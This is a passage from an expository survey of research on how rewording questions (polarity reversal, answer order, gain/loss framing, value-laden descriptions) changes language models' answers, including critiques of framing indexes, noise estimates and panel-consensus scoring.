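To measure how often a panel's answers flip, an investigator needs rewordings that leave the correct answer unchanged and a rule for deciding when an answer has changed. Both are hard to get because most rewordings change several things at once.

### Kinds of reformulation

Researchers commonly use five kinds of change. The table shows each one applied to a question about a city council's plan to close a street to cars. The original wording is "Do you approve of the plan? Answer yes or no."

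| Change | New version | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Are you in favor of the plan?" | What "yes" means, the answer words and their order |
| Reversed polarity | "Do you oppose the plan?" | The plan, the answer words and their order |
| Answer order | "Answer no or yes." | The question and what each answer word means |
| Answer labels | "Answer A for yes or B for no." | The question, the two possible replies and their order |
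| Free text | "Say in your own words whether you approve." | The plan and the decision about it |

Paraphrases carry the most risk of changing the meaning. For example, "in favor of" may suggest more enthusiasm than "approve". Even seemingly trivial paraphrases can affect answers. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade text, rewording the instructions lowered the models' agreement score by 0.181 when they judged coherence, and by 0.034 to 0.057 when they judged factuality, preference or relevance. These drops were in addition to the disagreement that random text generation produces.

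Reversing a question's polarity changes what "yes" means, so the correct reply changes in a known way. This works for factual questions too. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) compares models' accuracy at picking the larger of two things with their accuracy at picking the smaller. Anyone who knows which is larger also knows which is smaller, so a difference in accuracy must come from the question's form.

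Reordering or relabeling the answer options is the safest reformulation because it leaves the question unchanged, but it can reveal only response-format effects. Asking for free text removes the options altogether, but someone then has to interpret the replies. Telling models to pick, guess or coordinate with others is a different kind of change because it gives them a new task.

### Putting the answers on a common scale

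The usual scoring rule counts a "no" to "Do you oppose the plan?" as approval, because the model has rejected opposition. Elkins and Chun apply this rule to agree-or-disagree statements. They code "agree" as *d* = 1 and "disagree" as *d* = 0. The common score is *d* when the statement is positive ("They should do it") and 1 − *d* when it is negative ("They should not do it"). A model that agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the second scores 1 both times, so its answer counts as unchanged.

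The rule can also record approval where there is none. It counted 102 of Elkins and Chun's 198 hand-coded responses as approval, but human annotators found no genuine approval in 39 of them (38%): 25 opposed the action, 8 were uncertain, 5 were refusals or invalid, and 1 called the action permissible but not required. All nine approvals of the plain "should" statement were genuine, so the errors came from the other frames, and the scoring rule produced some of the apparent flips.

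In the 25 responses that opposed the action, the models gave an "agree" or "disagree" that implied approval, then argued against the action. They had to decide before giving their reasoning, which may have contributed to these contradictions. An investigator can reduce such errors by letting models decline to take a side and scoring those replies separately.

### An index of sensitivity to framing

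In a companion paper, *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, the same two researchers gave 14 ethical scenarios to 23 models. In one scenario, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Each model had to agree or disagree with four statements:

1. He should rob the store.
2. He should not rob the store.
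3. He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
4. He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

Each model responded to each statement 30 times. Elkins and Chun put the responses on the common scale and calculated the share that endorsed the robbery in each frame. Their index is the highest of the four shares minus the lowest. A model that endorses the robbery 40%, 55%, 45% and 70% of the time scores 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. A model that always approves or always disapproves scores 0.

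The mean index over all models and scenarios was 0.52, although the paper gives 0.53 where it interprets the result. Elkins and Chun had decided in advance to call a score below 0.2 robust and a score of 0.5 or more highly fragile. Only 13% of the combinations of model and scenario were robust, and 45% were highly fragile. The average endorsement rates show where the changes occurred:

| Frame | Chinese commercial models | US commercial models | Small open-source models |
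|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 31% | 25% | 29% |
| Should not do it | 27% | 40% | 80% |
| Goal, even if it means doing it | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| Not the goal, if it means doing it | 49% | 61% | 97% |

The paper interprets the mean index as the effect of switching between "should" and "should not". That is too strong, because the index takes the largest gap among four frames, and the last two are not strictly equivalent to the first two. Someone could reject statement 4 because a father should try to save his daughter, without thinking he should rob a store to do it. The scoring rule would still record this as support for robbery. The highest rates in the table come from this frame. The first two frames provide cleaner evidence, and they still show a large change for the small open-source models, from 29% to 80%. For the Chinese models, the average fell by only four points, though opposite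 changes in different scenarios may have canceled out.

The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It reports 39,975 valid decisions from 23 models, but an appendix table shows that 2,190 of these came from three excluded models, leaving 37,785 from the 23. The main text gives the number of open-source models as eight, while one statistical comparison uses ten, and a chart of the results shows 28 models in total. These discrepancies are too small to explain an index of 0.52, but they make it somewhat unclear which models went into each average.

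Some models did better with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning version of Grok-4.1 had an index of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the version without reasoning. Other model families improved less, and in some scenarios reasoning made the answers less stable. The two versions of a model may differ in their training, so reasoning may not account for all of the improvement.

### How much of the change is noise

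The index can never be negative, so random variation between frames always pushes it up. Suppose a model has a 0.5 probability of endorsing an action in every frame. Its true index is 0. But in 30 responses it will rarely endorse the action exactly 15 times. The standard deviation of the observed rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 0.091. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of four such rates is about 2.06 standard deviations, which gives

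2.06 × 0.091 ≈ 0.19.

A model unaffected by wording would therefore have an average index of 0.19, just under the 0.2 cutoff for "robust". On a single scenario, it would score 0.2 or more nearly half the time. The problem is smaller for a model that answers more consistently. If the true rate is 0.9, noise alone gives an index of about 0.11. Using two frames reduces the 0.19 to 0.10, and taking 300 responses per frame instead of 30 reduces it to 0.06. Indexes from studies with different numbers of frames or responses are therefore not directly comparable.

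Noise cannot explain a mean score of 0.52, but it makes the lower scores hard to interpret. In their study of 16 models, Elkins and Chun simulated the index that chance alone would produce for each model and subtracted it from the model's score. This lowered the score of Phi-4-mini, a small open-source model, only from 0.86 to 0.81, but it lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.18 to 0.07. Every model still scored higher than in any of the 2,000 simulations without a framing effect.

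An investigator can also measure the noise directly by repeating each question unchanged. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) did this with requests for high-stakes advice that described the same probabilities as either gains or losses. The models answered each version three times. With conversational prompts, two answers to the same version disagreed in 7% of comparisons, while answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed in 34%, so most of the disagreement between the versions came from the framing.

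Turning off the randomness changes what the index measures, though it seems like an easier solution. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* tested three models on five scenarios this way, with one response per frame, and the mean index rose from 0.67 to 0.80. Its authors concluded that randomness partly hides the models' sensitivity to framing. But with only one response, the endorsement rate in each frame must be 0 or 1, and so must the index. A model that approves 60% of the time in one frame and 40% in another scores 0.2 with repeated sampling. If it always gave its more likely answer, it would score 1 with the same underlying preferences. Chance could also easily have produced the rise.

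### Separating a model's stance from the answer format

A large index does not show what changed the answers. When a model replies "yes", it affirms something, uses a particular word and often picks the option printed first. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these features separately to find out which influence the answers. The experiment ran 1.35 million trials using 20 moral dilemmas and ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, with some models tested at several reasoning settings.

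To see why the printed order matters, imagine a model with no opinion about the street plan that picks the last printed option 70% of the time. It gives these answers:

| Question | Printed order | Model says "yes" | Approval on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve? | yes, no | 30% | 30% |
| Oppose? | yes, no | 30% | 70% |
| Approve? | no, yes | 70% | 70% |
| Oppose? | no, yes | 70% | 30% |

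If an investigator used only the first order, approval would appear to rise by 40 points when "oppose" replaced "approve". With the options swapped, it would appear to fall by 40 points. Averaging over the two orders gives 50% approval for both questions, so the shift disappears.

Huang's analysis does the same thing with two subtractions. Let *d* be the approval rate for "approve?" minus the rate for "oppose?". For this model, *d* is −0.4 when "yes" comes first and +0.4 when "no" comes first. Half the difference (first minus second) is the position effect, −0.4, and the minus sign means a pull toward the last option. Half the sum is the word effect, which is 0. A different model that says "no" 70% of the time in either order has a *d* of −0.4 both times, so its word effect is −0.4 and its position effect is 0. If the test only printed "yes" first, the two models would be indistinguishable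 because both would have a *d* of −0.4.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest shift in the study, −0.91. Huang's method attributes −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to a preference for the last option. The exact sizes are uncertain because only 43% of the planned sets of questions had a readable answer in every version, but the estimates suggest that the answer format accounted for nearly all of the shift.

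Huang replaced the words "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, because swapping the order of the answers cannot separate the word "yes" from the act of affirming. In some versions A stood for yes and B for no, and in others the reverse. Combining the two labelings with both polarities and both printed orders gives eight versions of each question. If a model still favors the affirmative reply across all eight, neither the label nor the position can be the cause. Huang calls this preference verdict attachment.

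Some models had a strong verdict attachment even though their answers to the ordinary yes-or-no questions looked consistent. GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning turned off had the largest verdict attachment in the study, +0.42, but its answers shifted by only −0.08 between "approve?" and "oppose?", which could be due to chance. This can happen when a model favors affirming but avoids the word "yes". The two tendencies cancel in the ordinary test, so a flip close to zero doesn't rule out a bias.

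However, this hidden bias depends on how the question is reversed, so it is not a fixed trait of the model. In a follow-up, Huang recast the whole question instead of changing one verb, as when "Should the council close the street?" becomes "Should the council keep the street open?" GPT-5.6-Luna's verdict attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and a new pull toward the word "no" appeared.

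A small flip can also mean that the test used easy questions. Huang estimated each model's stance θ separately, from ratings of how acceptable each course of action was. The stance runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for a tie. The probability of approval in the two opposite frames is then modeled as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*)),

where *m* is the push from the frame and *s* is how gradually the model moves from rejection to approval. Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.2. At a tie, the two frames give approval rates of 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. If θ is 1, the rates are 99.8% and 98.2%, a gap of less than two points. The frame pushes equally hard in both cases, but the model is too decided in the second for it to matter.

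Gemini 3 Flash seems to be an example. Its flips were small, but it was close to a tie on only three of 18 dilemmas, and Huang's fit suggests a strong pull toward the word "no" and a weaker one toward the first option. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning also had small flips, but it was close to a tie on 17 of the 18, so its stability is better evidence that wording has little effect on it.

Reasoning reduced the largest format effects but did not remove them all. It moved Sonnet 4.5's overall shift 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, the maximum reasoning setting nearly eliminated the position effect but not the word effect. GPT-5.6-Luna's overall shift barely changed with more reasoning, but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22. The ordinary test would have missed this improvement. Models do not always reason when the setting allows it. Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning on 99% of its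 calls at the low setting.

Free-text replies avoid many of these problems. Huang had models describe what they would do in their own words, and two other models classified each reply. Both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never assigned opposite positions to the same reply. The results also had a median correlation of 0.87 with the acceptability ratings.

Elkins and Chun had less success using a model to classify replies. GPT-4o-mini identified support and opposition about as well as people did, but it never used the categories for uncertainty and refusal. The tasks differed, since Huang's models could write freely while Elkins and Chun's had to commit to "agree" or "disagree" first. But Huang also found that borderline replies were the hard ones to classify. When Huang classified a set of difficult cases without seeing the models' labels, nearly all the disagreements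 were about whether a reply took a position, and only one was about which position.

### Probabilities that should add up to one

Yes-or-no answers don't show how confident a model is, so an investigator can ask for probabilities instead. The investigator can then check the answers to reversed questions with simple arithmetic. If a sealed box contains one token, either red or blue, the probabilities of red and blue must add up to 1.

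In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) applied this check to three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Each model played a member of a group whose members tell each other their opinions. It received a claim, its current probability for that claim and its neighbors' probabilities, then replied with an updated probability. For the opposite claim, the researchers also subtracted every probability they gave the model from 1. For example, a starting probability of 0.25 that the token was red became 0.75 that it was blue.

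If *q*₀ is the model's probability for a claim and *q*₁ is its probability for the opposite claim, the discrepancy is *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1. Qwen's average discrepancy was 0.18 over 2,304 simulated situations and 0.19 over 48 real claims from fact-checking organizations.

Errors on individual pairs are much larger than that average, because some pairs add up to more than 1 and others to less. Averaging the discrepancies without their signs gives 0.33. The difference is greatest for the claims that fact-checkers had rejected, where the signed average was 0.02 and the unsigned average was 0.29. Scoring each pair separately avoids this canceling, but it also counts random variation as inconsistency. Suppose a model answers 0.2 or 0.8 at random to each question. Its average answers add up to exactly 1, yet individual pairs miss by 0.3 on average. Imel and Qi therefore drew 80 answers to each question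 in a smaller test and found that the average answers still failed to add up to 1.

The discrepancies were also two to ten times larger than the change from a paraphrase that kept the same polarity, so unfamiliar wording probably doesn't fully explain them. Trouble with the word "not" probably doesn't either, since the main test used positive descriptions such as "red" and "blue". But the failures were far from universal. When Qwen could see a record of the actual outcome, 215 of its 288 pairs added up to exactly 1.

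A simple repair is to average *q*₀ with 1 − *q*₁. If a model gives "red" 0.8 and "blue" 0.5, the repaired probability of red is (0.8 + (1 − 0.5))/2 = 0.65, and the repaired probability of blue is 0.35. The repaired answers always add up to 1, but they may not be accurate. A model that answers 0.9 to both questions gets a repaired probability of 0.5, which is consistent but provides no information about the token.

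### From single models to panels

An average over models or questions can hide changes in a panel's answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 models. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, but in some cases more than 23% of individual answers switched between right and wrong. If a model gains 12 correct answers and loses 12 others, its accuracy stays the same although 24 answers have changed. An investigator therefore has to score a panel one question at a time.

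Suppose ten models answer a question several times in each of two frames. The investigator puts the answers on a common scale, takes each model's most frequent answer, and counts a consensus when at least eight models agree. A consensus from the first frame is stable if at least eight models agree on the same answer in the second, reversed if at least eight agree on a different answer, and lost if no answer reaches eight. Eight is an arbitrary threshold, so the investigator should choose it before seeing the results.

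The same average inconsistency can lead to any of these outcomes. Each entry in the following table gives a model's approval rate in the first frame and then in the second.

| | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models 1 to 4 | 70%, then 30% | 100%, then 0% | 100%, then 60% |
| Models 5 to 10 | 70%, then 30% | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 60% |
| Average change per model | 40 points | 40 points | 40 points |
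| Models that mostly approve | 10, then 0 | 10, then 6 | 10, then 10 |
| Outcome | Reversed consensus | Lost consensus | Stable consensus |

In Panel A, every model leans slightly one way and the new frame pushes all of them past the midpoint. In Panel B, four models change completely and the other six do not change. The models in Panel C change as much as those in Panel A, but they start with such strong approval that none crosses the midpoint.

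Panel A could consist of ten copies of the model that has no opinion and tends to pick the last printed option. With "no" printed first, that model approves 70% of the time when the question uses "approve" and 30% when it uses "oppose". The panel would look unanimous in both frames, but its answer would reverse completely from one to the other.

The outcome also depends on how many answers each model gives. If each model answers only once, Panel A will have about seven approvals in the first frame and three in the second, and it will reach the threshold of eight in the first frame only 38% of the time. Panel C will go from ten approvals to about six, so it will usually appear to lose its consensus. Repeated answers reduce the effect of chance, so they show more clearly what each model tends to say.

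The result also depends on which models are on the panel. In Elkins and Chun's 16-model study, changing "should rob the store" to "should not rob the store" raised endorsement of the robbery from 40% to 98% among US commercial models, but only from 25% to 41% among Chinese models. A panel of only US models could therefore shift together on this question, while a mixed panel would split.

Researchers often summarize a panel by how often two of its members agree. In the same study, this figure fell from 73% with "should" to 59% with "should not". If 16 models split in the same proportion on every scenario, these figures would correspond to a majority of 13 or 14 with "should" and about 12 with "should not". Pairwise agreement cannot detect a reversed consensus, because if all 16 models approve in one frame and disapprove in the other, every pair agrees both times.

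*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) looked for features of a wording that make models agree more. It scored agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Across 50 prompts, features such as length, choice of verb and sentence structure accounted for 26% to 48% of the variation in agreement. Random groupings of the prompts accounted for just as much, because each set contained only about five paraphrases. With so few wordings, an investigator can easily find a pattern that is due to chance.

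Chance alone can often make a panel lose its consensus, but it rarely reverses one. Suppose each of ten models independently approves with probability 0.8 and answers once. At least eight approve 68% of the time. If a panel reaches that threshold and then answers the same question again, it loses its consensus 32% of the time, even though the wording hasn't changed. The probability that it reverses, with eight or more models disapproving, is less than 1 in 10,000. Even if every model is guessing at 50%, a panel that has reached a consensus reverses only about 5% of the time. Lost consensus can therefore come from chance or from a few unstable models, while frequent reversals suggest that something, possibly a response-format effect, pushed many of the models in the same direction.

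Investigators usually test only questions on which the panel first agreed, which makes the problem with lost consensus worse. Some of that agreement was lucky, and the panel will lose part of the lucky agreement on a second try. Investigators can correct for this by asking each question again in its original wording as well as in the new one. If a panel agrees on 1,000 questions, then loses its consensus on 80 when they are repeated unchanged and on 200 when they are reworded, the rewording accounts for about 120 of the 200 losses.

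## Human framing effects and their replication in language models

Psychologists were rewording questions to study human judgment decades before anyone tried it on language models. Their most famous example is the disease problem, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Researchers have since given this problem and many like it to language models, which, like people, often change their answers when the wording changes. But the models' training data also includes descriptions of these experiments, so a result that matches the human one could reflect sensitivity to wording, recall of the published findings, or both.

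### The disease problem

Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and they chose between two programs for fighting it. One group of 152 people read about lives saved:

- Program A saves 200 people.
- Program B has a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody.

Another group of 155 read about deaths:

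- Under Program C, 400 people die.
- Under Program D, there is a 1/3 probability that nobody dies and a 2/3 probability that all 600 die.

Programs A and C are identical, and so are B and D. Yet 72% of the first group chose the sure program, compared with 22% of the second.

Both programs save 200 people on average, since the gamble has a one-third chance of saving all 600. A person can reasonably prefer either program, but choosing the certain one when the description mentions lives saved and the gamble when it mentions deaths violates the principle of invariance. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this switch to the starting point that each description suggests. Compared with 600 deaths, 200 survivors look like a gain, and people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain. Compared with no deaths, 400 deaths look like a loss, and people tend to take risks to avoid losses.

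Each participant saw only one version, so nobody was observed changing their mind. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen the sure program in one version and the gamble in the other. The majority choice reversed, although neither majority would meet an eight-in-ten threshold for consensus.

The effect has replicated well in people, but it is probably smaller than the original experiment suggested. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the disease problem in the Many Labs project, with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples, and found an effect about half as large. That would be a gap of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points instead of 50. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, cites a 1998 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger that also found a robust effect of moderate size.

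### Early tests on language models

In 2022, Jones and Steinhardt used framing and other human biases to predict how OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models would fail. They worked mainly with Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 trained to write programs, and found that placing irrelevant code before a task caused predictable mistakes. In 2023, Suri and colleagues reported a human-like framing effect in ChatGPT, and Talboy and Fuller demonstrated several human biases in language models. Two 2024 studies summarized in *CogBias* found framing effects about as large as those in people, and sometimes larger in models trained to follow instructions. All these models are now obsolete, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

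Tjuatja and colleagues (2023) tested models on survey questions with changes of wording that are known to influence people, such as asking whether a government should "forbid" something instead of whether it should "not allow" it. Most of the models did not reproduce the human pattern, but their answers did change when the questions contained typing errors, which make little difference to people. A model can therefore be sensitive to wording without showing a human-like framing effect.

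The disease problem is particularly hard to use as a test because textbooks and articles print it with its results. A model that chooses the sure program when outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths, may be responding to the wording, but it may also recognize the experiment and give the expected answers, or repeat memorized results. A model that answers both versions consistently may have learned from the same textbooks that they are equivalent, and may still be sensitive to framing in problems it has not read about.

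### When the prompt names the experiment

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate these explanations by changing two features of the prompts given to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Some prompts told the model it was in a framing experiment, and others presented the same choice as a routine task. Some used the disease problem, and others used an invented logistics failure with the same structure. Bose measured the framing effect as the share of replies that chose the sure option in the gain version minus the share that chose it in the loss version. The 1981 experiment gives 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50 on this measure.

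| Scenario | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Invented logistics problem | 0.02 | 0.79 |

When the prompt named the experiment, the model chose the sure option for the disease problem 99.4% of the time in the gain version and 37.5% of the time in the loss version. When the prompt didn't name it, the model chose the sure option nearly every time in both versions. A researcher who used only the named prompt would have reported a stronger framing effect than the one found in humans.

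Memorized percentages cannot fully explain this, because they should have produced a larger effect on the disease problem than on the invented one. But the model may have learned the general pattern that people in framing experiments avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, and applied it to new material. Bose suggests a test that could help, in which the prompt mislabels the disease problem as a study of some other bias. If the framing effect disappears, the model was probably following the label.

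The unnamed model favored the sure option so strongly that this could have hidden a moderate effect of wording in the two results of 0.02, as with the decided models in Huang's moral dilemmas. In another of Bose's conditions, adding a sentence that described the model as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing with others reduced its choice of the sure option to about half in both versions, leaving room for wording to change its choices. The effect was still only 0.04 on the disease problem, and it was −0.14 on the logistics problem, the opposite of the human direction. The model's strong default therefore does not seem to have hidden a human-like effect, although the added sentence may have changed more than the default. When the prompt also named the experiment, the same sentence reversed the effect, to −0.32 and −0.46.

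The framing results come from one model and one scenario of each kind, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.79 may reflect those particular scenarios. The comparison with the human figure of 0.50 is also loose, because that figure describes how a group of people divided, while the model's figure describes how often one system gave each reply when asked about 160 times. Still, naming the experiment changed the results so much that anyone testing a panel should keep words like "framing" and "bias" out of the prompts. Otherwise the models may all change their answers because they agree about how the experiment is supposed to turn out.

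### One game in two wordings

The largest reversal across many models comes from a voting game. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave it to 82 models from 11 families. Everyone votes for option A or option B, and the outcome depends on how many people choose B:

| Your vote | Fewer than half choose B | At least half choose B |
|---|---|---|
| A | You survive | You survive |
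| B | You die | You survive |

In the individual wording (the paper's Scenario A), anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half choose B. In the collective wording (Scenario B), anyone who chooses B dies if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. Both prompts asked what the model would choose if it were a living person and told it to reply with only the letter A or B.

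Each model answered each wording 20 times, always in a new session with no memory of other replies and no contact with other models. That gave 1,640 replies per wording. Under the individual wording, 1,472 replies chose A, 70 chose B and 98 chose neither, usually because the model declined or explained itself without choosing. Under the collective wording, 346 chose A, 1,128 chose B and 166 chose neither. The share choosing B rose from 4.3% to 68.8%, or from 4.5% to 76.5% if we leave out the replies that chose neither.

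| Family | Models | Chose B, individual wording | Chose B, collective wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85% |
| Doubao | 4 | 0% | 84% |
| Kimi | 3 | 0% | 80% |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% |
| Qwen | 15 | 5% | 71% |
| Grok | 3 | 3% | 68% |
| GLM | 8 | 4% | 46% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% |

When the Claude models picked an option, they reversed as completely as the Mistral models. They chose A in all 210 such replies to the individual wording and B in all 200 such replies to the collective wording. Claude's figure in the table is 71%, rather than 100% like Mistral's, only because the other 80 replies to the collective wording chose neither option. The overall result also doesn't depend on the three largest families. If every family counts equally, the share choosing B still rises from 4.2% to 68.1%.

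Suppose each family has one vote, which is its most frequent reply. All 11 families vote for A under the individual wording, and 9 of the 11 vote for B under the collective wording. With a threshold of 80%, this is a reversed consensus. But one of the nine, GLM, gave B in only 46% of its replies. If a vote required more than half of a family's replies, only eight families would vote for B, and the result would be a lost consensus.

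The 1,640 replies per wording are weaker evidence than 1,640 independent observations would be, although Wang and Zhang's statistical tests treat them as independent. Wang and Zhang used a low randomness setting, so a model's 20 replies are often nearly identical. The number of models, 82, is a better measure of the sample size, and many of those models are closely related. This hardly matters for a change of 64 points, but it does matter for DeepSeek, which looks the most stable. DeepSeek's models chose B in 21 of 60 replies (35%) under the collective wording, and a single model that always chose B would account for 20 of those. DeepSeek's average could therefore come from models that disagree with each other.

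### Whether the two wordings give the same information

Wang and Zhang describe the two wordings as logically equivalent and provide a table of outcomes to verify it. The table includes some outcomes that the prompts leave to the reader. This is what each prompt actually contains:

| Vote and result | Individual wording | Collective wording |
|---|---|---|
| A, and most choose A | You survive | Not mentioned |
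| A, and most choose B | You survive | You survive |
| B, and most choose A | You die | You die |
| B, and most choose B | Not mentioned | You survive |
| A, and the vote is tied | You survive | Not mentioned |
| B, and the vote is tied | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A careful reader can fill in nearly all the gaps. If B voters die when fewer than half choose B, they presumably live otherwise. If B voters are the ones who die when A wins, A voters presumably live. The collective wording has no rule for a tie, but an exact tie among billions of people is too unlikely to affect the choice.

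The gaps favor different options, though. The individual wording omits the fact that B voters live if B wins, and the models rejected B. The collective wording omits the fact that A voters live if A wins, and most models rejected A. In each case, the missing fact was the best thing about the rejected option. Some of the change may therefore come from models misunderstanding the rules because they failed to infer the missing fact. The experiment did not check their understanding with questions such as what happens to an A voter if most people choose A.

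The two wordings also give the rules in a different order. The individual wording ends its rules with B voters dying, and the collective wording ends them with everyone surviving because B won. Swapping the two sentences of the collective wording would show how much the order matters. Option A was the safe option in both prompts, so a constant preference for the letter A could have lowered the share choosing B in both, but it could not explain the change between the wordings.

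Evidence from people suggests that the omitted fact about A does not fully explain the choice of B. The same game, with a red button for A and a blue button for B, has circulated online since at least early 2023 and went viral in late April 2026, according to Know Your Meme. YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) surveyed American adults the following month. It used a collective wording but made it clear that people who press red survive even if blue loses. Still, 64% chose blue and 19% chose red.

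### What the reversal shows

For someone who cares only about staying alive, A is never worse than B and is sometimes better, which game theorists call weak dominance. It might therefore seem that A is the correct answer and that the collective wording misled most models.

However, the game has more than one stable outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Everyone choosing A is an equilibrium, because a person who switched to B would die. Any outcome in which at least half choose B, including everyone choosing B, is also an equilibrium, because everyone already survives and nobody gains by switching. Open Forum's *Them or us?*, an article about the viral version, connects the red button with the Nash equilibrium, but outcomes with a blue majority also qualify.

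Everyone survives if all choose A or if at least half choose B. The first condition fails if even one person chooses B by mistake, and that person dies, whereas the second still holds if up to half the population chooses A. Someone who expects a few people to choose B regardless, and who cares about them, therefore has a reason to hope that B wins. But voting for B helps only if that vote decides the result, and the voter dies if B loses. People can understand the rules and still weigh that risk differently.

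The game also differs from the stag hunt, where two hunters who cooperate each get more than a hunter who plays safe. Here a B voter who succeeds gets only what an A voter gets anyway. A population could settle on B, so B is an alternative in roughly Lewis's sense, but the options are not interchangeable like the left and right sides of the road, because A protects the voter whatever other people do.

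The reversal is therefore good evidence that the rules alone did not determine the models' answers, but it doesn't show what did. The collective wording may have led the models to give weight to everyone's survival instead of their own, or to predict more votes for B. It may also have made B a focal point by putting it next to the words "everyone will survive". An investigator could narrow this down by stating in both prompts that the voter cares only about their own survival. If the voter also does not know how others will vote, A is the correct answer in either wording, and a panel that still chose B would be mistaken.

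Wang and Zhang separated the replies that came with a visible reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

| Replies | Chose B, individual wording | Chose B, collective wording |
|---|---|---|
| Without visible reasoning | 5.4% | 81.1% |
| With visible reasoning | 0.3% | 25.4% |

Models that reasoned visibly may have noticed more often that A is always safe. If so, many of the other models chose B because they had not worked through the rules rather than because they cared more about other people. But the replies with reasoning probably came from a different mix of models than those without, and the paper does not compare the same models with reasoning on and off.

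Wang and Zhang also proposed that models are more sensitive to framing when they cannot communicate. Their experiment could not test this because it had no condition in which the models communicated.

The software company Opper has tested versions of the game on somewhat newer models. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, which used an individual wording, all five models chose red, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In its *AI Roundtable Poll*, which used a collective wording, four models split two to two. Another run of apparently the same question went three to one for red. Each model voted once, so these results only illustrate the effect. With the collective wording, the models seem to have stopped agreeing on red without coming to agree on blue. Opus 4.7 did change from red to blue. The collective wording made it clear that red voters survive if blue loses, so the omission of that fact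 cannot explain the change.

### Framing in high-stakes decisions

The disease problem and the voting game are single puzzles, and a model could be unusually unstable on either. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced FRAGILE, a benchmark of 24,070 scenarios. Each requires a choice between two options in a moral dilemma, a medical emergency with too few resources, a U.S. Supreme Court case or a conflict between personal obligations. The main tests used three small open models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

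A language model rewrote the scenarios by describing the situation in terms of a particular value, adding a time horizon to the options, or making one option more vivid. For example, "censor the post" became an instruction to hit censor and stop the post from spreading. The researchers sampled each model's answer several times, took the majority answer, and counted a flip when it differed between the original and rewritten versions.

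The paper and the abstract of *FRAGILE*, the version presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, both give an average flip rate of 28.6%. In the paper's detailed results, however, 28.6% is the figure for Llama alone. Mistral's is 21.9% and Qwen's is 32.3%, so the three average 27.6%. A comparison with ordinary paraphrases changes the interpretation much more than this small difference does. Hwang and colleagues also gave the models paraphrases with no deliberate frame, and these often changed the answer too. The following figures are averages over the three models.

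| Kind of frame | Flips with the frame | Flips with a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Value-laden description | 41% | 20% |
| Short or long time horizon | 30% | 20% |
| Vivid description | 13% | 15% |

Value-laden descriptions roughly doubled the flip rate, and vivid descriptions added nothing. About a fifth of the decisions in the first two rows would probably have changed with any rewording. Many paraphrase flips were close calls, where a small shift between the options changed the majority. Value-laden descriptions changed the decision and moved at least 15% of the model's sampled answers from one option to the other in roughly a third of cases, compared with only 13% for paraphrases.

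The benchmark also makes flips more likely than neutral rewording would, because each frame favors the option that the model had rejected. If a model had chosen option 1, the rewritten scenario emphasized a value that supported option 2, or attached immediate consequences to option 2 and distant ones to option 1. This is a reasonable test of how easily someone could steer a model, but it does not estimate how often a model's answers would differ between two users who happened to describe the same problem differently.

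Some of the frames may also change the facts. In one of the paper's examples, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes a contested idea that opens a debate. A moderator could defend removing the first and keeping the second. The highest flip rates came from adding time horizons to medical emergencies: 79% for Llama, 56% for Mistral and 55% for Qwen. A doctor who learns that one patient's outcome depends on what happens right now has a good reason to treat that patient first. The benchmark's automated checks, which agreed fairly well with human ratings, scored the rewritten scenarios highly for preserving the facts. But premise 2 of the argument from flips to convention requires the wordings to be equivalent for the decision at hand, and in these examples they may not be.

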